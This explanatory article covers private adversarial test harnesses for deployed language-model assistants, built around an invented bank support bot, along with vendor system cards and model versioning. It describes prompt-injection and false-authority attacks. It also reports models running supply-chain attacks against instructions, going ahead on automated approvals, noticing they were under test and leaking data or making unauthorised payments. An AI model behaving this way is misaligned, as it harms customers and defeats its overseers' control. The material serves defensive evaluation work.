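# Private adversarial testing of the exact AI model version an organisation serves, and how often to repeat it

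## What a private adversarial harness is and what it consists of

A private adversarial harness is a collection of attacks that an organisation keeps unpublished and runs repeatedly against the AI system it offers its users, together with the software that sends the attacks, the scoring and the records. The system contains a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to text. An attack is an input written to make the system do something its operator forbids, such as revealing a stranger's data.

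A private adversarial harness is worth building because users rarely interact with a model on its own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts prompts, safety policies, document search, memory, tool connections and human operators as parts of a language model system. It notes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a program that can write to a database. Yet much of the testing work has covered only the models. That concern led to a pilot project, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), that matched 17 companies deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. A model developer's published safety results, however careful, come from the developer's own test conditions.

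### The system under test

In this example, a bank puts a support assistant on its website. The bank, the assistant and all figures about them are invented. A logged-in customer can ask about fees or query a payment, and the assistant can look up accounts to answer.

The assistant normally runs on a hosted API model, which sits on the provider's servers and which the bank reaches over the network. When that service is down, the assistant falls back on an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) anyone can download. The bank keeps one download, an open-weight snapshot, on its own servers and can identify it by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files that changes if the files change. The bank has no files to fingerprint for the hosted model, so it has to rely on the provider's word about what the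 model's name refers to.

A pinned model ID is a name that the provider says always refers to the same release. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer release. Anthropic uses both for its Claude models. From the 4.6 generation onwards, each model ID maps to one fixed snapshot, and an updated version gets a new ID. The older short name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 has routed requests to the model gpt-5.6-sol since July 2026. A team that tests an alias in spring and again in autumn may have tested two different models without noticing. The invented bank uses a pinned ID.

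The weights are only one part of the served configuration, which is everything that shapes an answer in production. At the bank it also includes:

- the system prompt, a standing instruction that the bank puts ahead of every conversation, telling the model what the assistant is for and what it may not discuss;
- retrieval, a search step that fetches passages from the bank's help pages and adds them to the text the model receives;
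- tools, which are functions the model can call, here the account lookup;
- guardrails, which are filters or classifiers outside the model that block or alter inputs or outputs;
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and the serving software that runs the model.

Small changes to this list can matter a good deal. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a constructed example in which an assistant with a one-line system prompt discloses a client's home address, but declines the same request when a longer prompt rules out private contact details. The guide also describes a real case in which testers of a manufacturer's internal chatbot found that guardrails could pass in English but fail in Chinese, and that retrieval had increased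 what could leak.

The bank therefore needs to run the whole set of tests on the fallback model as well, because that model has different weights and serves customers through the same web page during an outage. The bank thus serves two configurations. For each run, it keeps a record called the manifest, which lists the identifiable parts of the configuration it tested.

### What the bank must prevent

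The most serious failure is disclosing another customer's data. Whether an answer counts as disclosure depends on the deployment. IMDA gives the example of a bank employee, who may properly see several clients' balances through an internal chatbot, while the same answer from a public chatbot is an immediate violation. A general-purpose test can't distinguish between these two cases.

Unauthorised tool calls are a separate failure because the harm can happen before the assistant replies. If the model looks up an account that the customer does not own and then declines to discuss it, the reply looks fine, but the lookup has still happened.

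The bank also forbids its assistant from recommending investments, even good ones. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) calls this out-of-scope advice and notes that it can breach regulatory boundaries even when it is technically correct.

The last item on the bank's list is that the assistant must not refuse legitimate customers. An assistant that refused everybody would pass every test on data, tools and advice, but it would be useless. The harness therefore pairs attacks with matched benign cases, which are harmless requests that resemble an attack, such as a customer asking hurriedly and a little rudely for her own address.

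A customer may type an attack into the assistant, or an outsider may plant one in something the system will later read, such as the reference line of a payment. The planted kind is called indirect prompt injection, and a bank that screens only what customers type does not protect against it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "prompt injection" for any case in which the system treats attacker-controlled content as instructions. This overlaps with "jailbreaking", their term for getting a model to violate its safety policies.

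### One test case from attack to comparison

Suppose the bank sets up a test copy of its customer database with two fictitious customers, A and B. In the test case, a user logged in as A claims to be a branch manager with an urgent problem and asks for B's home address.

IMDA divides an adversarial prompt into a technique (here the false claim of authority) and a goal (B's address). This is useful because testers can combine techniques and goals in new ways. In one project that IMDA reports, a company supplied 68 seed questions for its customer-service chatbots. The testing firm AIDX used language models to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts, then applied ten attack techniques to those prompts.

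The harness sends the message along the same path as a real customer's message, with the production system prompt, guardrails and tools in place. If it went straight to the model, the bank would be testing a system that no customer uses.

The harness stores each answer along with every tool call the model made while producing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording intermediate steps as well as final outputs. It also helps to know which part of the system stopped an attack. If the model complied and only the output filter caught the address, the customer sees the same refusal as if the model had declined, but the bank would leak the address if the filter failed.

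The next component is the judge, the person, program or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. A short program is enough for this case because B's address is a made-up string that occurs nowhere else. The program searches the answer for the address and checks the tool log for a lookup of B's account. It would miss a reworded address, so a person should still read a sample. Whether a paragraph about savings rates amounts to investment advice is much harder to settle by string search, so the bank would probably use a second language model as judge, with people checking some of its verdicts. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes a judge that receives one prompt, one response and a specification of correct behaviour, and returns pass or fail. According to the paper, a lenient judge misses real failures, a strict one overcounts them, and with only one judge nobody can tell which is happening.

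Sampling can produce different answers to the same message, so the harness repeats the case, say ten times. It then computes the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result, under a stated number of attempts and a stated scoring rule. Those conditions are easy to leave out, and they change the ASR a lot. For example, if an attack on an assistant works on 5% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries against the same assistant succeeds at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

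ASR also depends on which attacks are used. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues that attacks on a banking chatbot, for example, must concern banking, or the score will mislead. It also warns that a score from a single session may not be reproducible, and that ASR alone is not a fair basis for comparing different applications. ASR is therefore most useful for comparing a system with its own earlier scores.

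The last step is to compare the new results with earlier ones. The bank keeps a regression set, which is a fixed group of test cases, and a full run executes the whole set with all its repeats. Zhou recommends checking each new configuration against earlier baselines for newly broken constraints, such as weakened refusals, and does not expect the text to stay identical. If the branch-manager case succeeded in none of ten attempts last time and in three of ten today, the change deserves a look but is weak evidence by itself. Even if nothing had changed, three successes falling at random among the twenty attempts would all land in the newer run about one time in ten.

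### Benchmarks, red-team exercises and live monitoring

Organisations already have three other ways to find such failures, and a harness replaces none of them.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method that anyone can apply to many systems. The bank's regression set is also a benchmark in a loose sense. Public benchmarks help the bank compare products when choosing a model, but they are not tailored to the bank. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for undesirable content and prompt injection but none for data leakage, because leakage depends on the particular data an application can reach. Even a relevant benchmark may be unsuitable as published. IMDA notes that the prompt-injection part of Meta's CyberSecEval 4 alters the system prompt, so it cannot be used unmodified to test a finished application. Another drawback of public benchmarks is that developers and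 attackers can read the prompts.

In a red-team exercise, people act like attackers to find new failures, often with the help of software. They can find failures that nobody thought to put in a test set, including some that emerge only over a long conversation. Results are hard to compare between exercises because different people on different days try different attacks. If they find six problems in March and two in September, the assistant may have improved or the September team may have been less inventive. Automated attackers that adapt to the assistant's replies have the same problem to a lesser degree, because their attacks change when the assistant does.

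Even a large fixed set of prompts cannot replace a red team for finding rare failures, because it samples blindly, unlike a skilled attacker. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases, with 99.99% confidence, takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. That looks too low. If prompts fail independently, 10,000 of them have only about a 63% chance of showing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. The corrected figure strengthens IMDA's conclusion that blind brute force may be impractical.

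Monitoring live traffic means watching what real users send and what the system answers. The things Zhou suggests tracking include user feedback, refusal rates and the mix of query types. Monitoring can catch an attack that neither the red team nor the test writers imagined, and it shows how often ordinary customers run into refusals. But it shows only what somebody has already tried, and by then a customer's data may have leaked. Changes in the results are also hard to interpret. If refusals rise in the bank's logs, the assistant may have become stricter, or customers may have begun asking for things it should refuse. A harness uses the same questions each time, which rules out the second explanation.

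The harness misses any attack outside its test cases. An unchanged score means that the system resists those attacks about as well as before, but a new technique can defeat it the next day. The harness therefore needs new cases from the other sources. Zhou describes a two-stage routine in which testers first explore freely and then turn a selection of the successful attacks into reproducible test cases. Incidents from live traffic can also become test cases once someone has removed the customers' details.

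### Where the practice comes from

A private adversarial harness combines regression testing with red teaming. Software engineers do regression testing by rerunning old tests after every change to find out whether it broke something that used to work. In red teaming, security teams imitate an attacker's tactics to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The combination needs some adjustment for language models. Traditional software tests, as Zhou observes, rely on the same input giving the same output and on a clear definition of the right answer, and language models often provide neither. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that every new deployment pass the full regression suite before release. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, someone has to choose a limit that the failure rate must stay below for the model to pass.

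Among public bodies, IMDA comes closest to recommending the whole practice. Its voluntary guidelines advise repeating the same tests after significant changes to the model, system prompt, architecture or integrations, and running a smaller subset at scheduled reviews. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports parts of the practice. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to develop assessments around their own objectives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents an earlier draft on automated testing of models and agents. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also covers automated evaluations and describes scale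 and consistency across models as their strengths.

Support for keeping the tests private is weaker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list held-out private evaluations as a defence against people who tamper with training or evaluation data, but IMDA encourages organisations to consider public benchmarks first where these are well designed and match their situation. The advice to repeat tests is also based more on experience than on experiments. IMDA drew on practitioners and a public consultation, and Zhou drew on earlier literature and work with one assistant in a clinical research platform. Neither offers a controlled comparison of organisations that run such a harness with those that do not.

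## What vendors' published safety results cover and leave out

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a major language model. It describes the model and reports the results of safety and capability tests. The bank in the running example would probably read one before choosing a model. The evidence is free and some of it is very good, but each result comes from a test run under conditions that differ from the bank's.

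### What three system cards tested

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, includes results on indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, ran 1,810 attacks selected from its own collection, the IPI Arena. It tried to make the model cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments while writing code, calling tools or operating a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate (ASR) was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

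This test is closer to the bank's concerns than most of the card. It used what OpenAI calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model), but that phrase doesn't specify whether the safeguards match those an API customer gets. OpenAI doesn't name the judge or the system prompt in its description of the result. The bank would in any case supply its own system prompt, tools and help pages, which the attacks in Gray Swan's collection were not written for.

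The 8.5% could also come from very different patterns of failure. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 0.6% per attempt would produce it. At the other extreme, 8.5% of the scenarios could fail every time and the rest never. Limiting repeated attempts would help the bank only in the first case. Readers can compare the rates for one and ten attempts, which OpenAI's chart also plots, to see which pattern is closer to the truth.

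OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests directly on the main model, without the safeguards it uses in production. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected those earlier models to do worse, and it warns that the scores don't represent real traffic. In its launch material, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, part of the gap comes from how it chose them.

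Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, covers tests of the model as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps using tools. Anthropic ran the tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in computer-use settings, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. It also helped most often with security tasks that were harmless or could serve either good or bad ends. Claude Code customers would have the additional safeguards, and the bank's customers would not be using Claude Code, so the result is at best a hint about how the model behaves without some of its protection.

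Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes its September flagship, one model sold with two levels of safeguards. The general public gets Fable, while vetted customers can get Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, so the results may understate how much Fable blocks, including harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will block some benign uses and that they trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. A bank customer who asks what to do after clicking a suspicious link might conceivably trigger one, and the bank would have to test Fable to find out.

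Outside testers don't always get the released model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. That version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

### A government test with the filters off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before its release. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises and checked whether it attacked software outside them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the test was entirely simulated, with the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-5.5 never completed one, while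 GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

AISI had a good reason to switch the classifiers off. In its account of a separate cyber evaluation, it explains that doing so lets it measure a model's underlying capabilities, and that the general public does not get models in this state. The bank's assistant can only look up accounts and answer questions, so a customer could hardly put it in a comparable situation. The 29.2% figure therefore does not predict how often the assistant would misbehave.

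The effect of the instructions is more useful to the bank. In what appears to be the same evaluation, OpenAI's card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled the internet out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% may reflect different runs or different counting rules. The bank's system prompt should therefore state which accounts and tools are off limits, and the harness should check whether the wording works, because the behaviour still occurred under the clearer instructions.

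AISI also found that Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. If the bank adds actions that need a person's approval, it should test what the assistant does when it receives an automated reply instead.

### Different configurations and different harms

OpenAI's card includes an unusually direct measurement of how much one part of a configuration can affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted harmful outcomes such as data leaks and unauthorised transactions. It ran the tests with and without the default confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user.

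| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Written instructions more than halved the rate for the three GPT-5.6 models and barely changed Astra's. They also swapped the ranking of Luna and Sol, although gaps of less than one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The bank writes its own instructions, so neither column measures its assistant's rate.

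Test results also depend on the model's settings. In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy outside its assigned task in 55.4% of attempts at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model work longest before it answers. OpenAI's launch announcement gave 48% for what looks like the same test, and a different effort setting may explain the gap. OpenAI reports many of these results at maximum effort, but the bank wants quick replies and would probably choose a lower setting.

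The customer's account may also change the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was trained so that the company can make it refuse more often for users flagged as potentially high risk. A bank that sends thousands of attacks from one test account might be flagged, and would then be testing a stricter assistant than the one its customers use.

The software around a model can change a score even more than instructions do. The clearest recent case comes from a capability test, ARC-AGI-3, which is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores on the same day, each from a different harness. ARC Prize uses "harness" more narrowly than the bank does, for the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness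 and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, while OpenAI quoted the 99.9% in its announcement. Both scores are real, but a customer that builds its own software around Astra can't assume it will get either one.

A test under exactly the bank's conditions would still be of limited use if it measured the wrong harm. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, while the bank worries about customer B's address, lookups of other people's accounts and investment advice. The test's method can also be too narrow. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations.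 For example, an assistant could refuse to give out B's address and then confirm it piece by piece over the next five messages.

### Public tests and selective reporting

Public test material may accidentally end up in a model's training data. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the older flaws might have been in the models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, so prior exposure probably doesn't explain its whole advantage, but a customer couldn't have learned that from the 100% score alone.

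A developer can also tune a model to a kind of attack without copying any test. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red in its internal prompt-injection evaluations, where Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. That result is unsurprising, because Astra had trained against the same kind of attacker. OpenAI handled this problem better in its fixed jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

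The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions differed only by chance, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above its true level.

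Singh and colleagues also studied tuning by training a model on different mixtures of data and testing it on prompts drawn from the Arena. The model won 49.9% of comparisons when 70% of its training data came from the Arena, against 23.5% when none did. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The study concerns users' preferences and is not evidence that any developer has picked its safety results in this way. The incentive is similar, though, and readers of a system card can't count the runs the developer left out.

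Developers also decide which tests to keep. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models were already getting top scores on them. That is sensible, but customers can't compare those scores from one model to the next. The choice of tests can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

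Published scores can also change after release. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after the card appeared, because it had misconfigured the original run. It also notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. A customer that records a score should also record the date and the edition of the card.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

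Astra's card reports two easily confused attack success rates for indirect prompt injection, 0.21% in OpenAI's internal test and 8.5% in Gray Swan's. Part of this roughly fortyfold difference arises because OpenAI averaged over single queries, while Gray Swan counted a success anywhere in 15 attempts. If attempts in the internal test were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 3.1%. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the attacks, the safeguards, the judge or failures that cluster in a few scenarios.

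Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (2026) that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of this kind. They treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying quantity, so two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the measurements are valid for both systems. To see how the second condition can fail, suppose two assistants each leak data in 10% of attempts, but the judge catches 90% of the first assistant's leaks and only 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second rewords what it reveals. The measured ASRs would be 9% and 6%, and the second assistant would look safer even though both leak equally often.

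Both conditions are hard to meet when comparing results from different developers, because each developer chooses its own attacks, number of attempts and scoring. OpenAI cautions against comparing even its own scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Comparing models within a single table is usually sounder, unless the prompts were chosen to defeat one of them.

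### What developers can test and customers cannot

A private harness can't replace the developers' testing. OpenAI, for instance, ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks replayed from its employees' use of its coding agent. A monitoring system that examined the models' private reasoning as well as their actions flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The bank has neither that volume of realistic agent work nor access to the reasoning. With failures this rare, a test of a few hundred cases would probably have found none.

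Outside specialists can find flaws that vendors miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining these flaws with an attack on the model itself, CAISI's team could take over the computer systems the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. Finding such a combination is very hard without expertise in both conventional security and language models.

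A bank is even less able to run its own tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It took AISI five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The test was meant to predict little, since the models' safeguards were disabled and there were no human defenders, among other limits listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result still matters to the bank's security team, which has to defend its network against attackers with such models, but it has little bearing on whether the support assistant will reveal an address.

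System cards also include unfavourable results, which makes them more credible than advertising. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate in its agent tests, and OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, which often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo therefore warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence about the model, and OpenAI published that warning.

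### Shortlists, first expectations and weak areas

Published numbers are most useful for ruling models out. Gray Swan runs an independent tracker that applies its own tests to models from many developers, which avoids some of the problems of comparing one developer's card with another's. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives some of the tracker's results for indirect prompt injection. Across 15 attacks, the probability of compromise was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Differences in the bank's system prompt and guardrails are unlikely to reverse a gap that large. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%) is too small to guide the choice. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable in these tests, which is a reason to examine the bank's fallback model closely.

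The vendor's numbers can also give the bank a rough idea of what to expect from its first run. If no attacks succeed, the bank should be suspicious, because its attacks may be weak or its judge may be missing successes. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found some way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. If the vendor reports an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts and the bank measures 60%, the bank should first check whether its guardrails are switched on and its judge is working. If both are working, it has probably found a weakness specific to its own prompts, tools or data.

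Finally, an organisation can use the cards to decide what to attack first. With the confirmation policy in place, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of OpenAI's workplace tests and made unauthorised transactions in 4.3%, but took no destructive actions. A bank considering Astra should therefore start with leaks and payments. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. To test for this, the bank could turn its branch-manager case into a ten-message conversation in which the caller gradually narrows down where B lives without ever asking for the address outright.

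## Identifying the exact system under test

An attack success rate applies only to the exact system tested. If a bank measures a rate of 4% in March and 9% in June, it needs to know what changed in between. It can't rely on the model's name for this, because the name can stay the same when the provider replaces a safety filter or someone at the bank edits the system prompt.

### What makes a reference stable

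Conventional software security largely solved this problem long ago. A firmware auditor quotes a hash of the file (firmware is the software built into a device), and anyone with a copy can later compute its hash to check whether the audit applies. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that hosted AI systems have no equivalent, and they define what one would have to achieve.

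Their definition uses an identifier *i*, such as a model name, and a resolution *r*, the mechanism that maps the identifier to a particular system configuration. It also uses a context *C*, which can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or some combination of these. The identifier is stable in that context if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. A model name could therefore be stable for a week in one region but unstable over a year or across several regions.

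A model alias resembles a branch in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their files, because both move to newer versions by design. A pinned model ID resembles a Git tag. Both are supposed to stay fixed, but a tag's owner can move it, and a provider can change the model behind an ID. Neither offers the guarantee of a Git commit hash, which can't move because Git computes it from the content.

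Ristea and Mavroudis call a security claim "bound" if its identifier leads to a configuration and is stable wherever people intend to use the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but later readers can't tell which system that was. For the bank, the identifier must be stable across all its customers from one full run to the next.

### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface can return a string called system_fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI says it identifies the backend configuration that produced the answer, and has advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the string could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 responses, 11,600 for each of six model names. They deliberately varied only the time, sending the same prompt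 in batches of 100 from one account and one network address, with a fixed random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero.

| Model name | Share of responses with the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
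| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Fingerprints also varied for the model names with dates, which are pinned. Even for the steadiest of these, two responses picked at random would have had the same fingerprint less than 19% of the time, so an alarm that went off at every new fingerprint would be useless.

The requests did not vary, so something on OpenAI's side did. The study doesn't show that the models behaved differently, because Ristea and Mavroudis analysed the fingerprints and not the text of the answers, and OpenAI has not published exactly what determines a fingerprint. A large pool of slightly different servers might produce dozens of fingerprints and nearly identical answers. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough. But by their definition, a reference fails only when it leads to *materially* different configurations, and you can't tell from a fingerprint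 whether a difference is material.

A customer could have used the fingerprints to work out which snapshot an alias pointed to, but not to confirm that the setup behind it had stayed the same. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot that OpenAI's documentation said it pointed to. The other two dated GPT-4o names shared no fingerprints with any other name in the study.

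OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses interface. GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models require that interface for any request that involves tool calls, so an assistant that looks up accounts, like the bank's, would get no fingerprint from them.

### What providers promise about a model name

Anthropic draws the clearest distinction between a model's weights and the systems around them. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change while the weights behind a model ID stay fixed. Anthropic says updates to these components occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and are the most likely explanation when a previously stable model ID behaves unexpectedly. A difference that is minor for most customers could still matter to the bank, for instance if a new classifier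 starts blocking people who ask about fraud on their accounts.

OpenAI also offers fixed releases. Its model reference page *GPT-5.6 Sol* presents snapshots as a way to lock in a specific version, and its *API Overview* recommends combining pinned versions with the customer's own evaluations. A model's behaviour can still change under the same name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models processed images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

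OpenAI intends some of its model names to refer to different models over time. It updated the model behind chat-latest four times between late June and late November 2026, and it recommends other models for production use. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API. The ChatGPT website is also a poor place to test attacks on an API model. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages when a conversation became sensitive.

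Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest case of a full version name that came to refer to a different model. Google released it for general use on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it on 8 October and began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A test harness that recorded only the name it sent would have continued without an error and attributed Gemini 3.8 Flash's results to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

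Google's rules were different on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. As of March 2026, Google said that requests for a retired model there typically return an error. Its list of automatically updated aliases included gemini-2.5-pro, which pointed to a stable version of the same name, so a customer couldn't have told from the name alone whether the model was pinned.

On Microsoft's Azure, customers choose how each deployment handles model upgrades. It can upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, upgrade automatically when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. With the last option, the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the model. Customers can look up the deployed version in the portal or through the API, so the test harness can record it before each run.

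Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, does not automatically move customers to a newer model. For models launched on or after 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* specifies a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model, after which requests fail. During that period, customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model. A bank that keeps an old model only for occasional comparison runs could therefore lose it before the notice period ends. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, models launched earlier get at least six months' notice.

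| Service | Notice | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Gemini API | Varies; 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google has redirected some names to newer models |
| Vertex AI (March 2026) | Google typically sets a retirement date at release | Requests typically fail |
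| Azure, standard deployments (April 2026) | At least 2 weeks before a new default version | Requests fail or the deployment upgrades, depending on the setting |
| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | 6 months or 45 days | Requests fail |

These periods are not reliable enough for planning to the exact day. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down three of the four dated models in the fingerprint study on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less.

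The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives dates for the services Anthropic runs itself, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude follow their own schedules. The bank's records should therefore name the platform as well as the model.

For a test team, a failed request is better than a silent redirect to another model. The failure interrupts the service, but everyone notices it, and the bank can test the replacement before switching. On Azure, the bank should turn off automatic upgrades and put the retirement date in its calendar.

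### What identifies an open-weight snapshot

The bank can check far more about its fallback model, because the files are on its own servers. It should download a specific commit of the model's repository, since the files on a branch may change. It should then hash every weight file, because large models come in several files and each hash covers only one.

The tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes, needs its own hash. So does the chat template, which joins the system prompt, the customer's messages and any tool results into one text, with markers between the parts. With the wrong template, the model may treat the bank's instructions as something the customer wrote. Serving software sometimes replaces the supplied template with another, so hashing the template file alone is not enough. A better check is to hash the exact sequence of pieces that reaches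 the model from a fixed test conversation.

An adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the model, can change its behaviour without changing the hashes of the original files. The bank therefore has to list the adapters it loads, particularly because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If a guardrail is itself a language model, the bank also has to record its hashes, template and settings, including the score above which it blocks an answer.

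### Quantization, serving software and outside hosts

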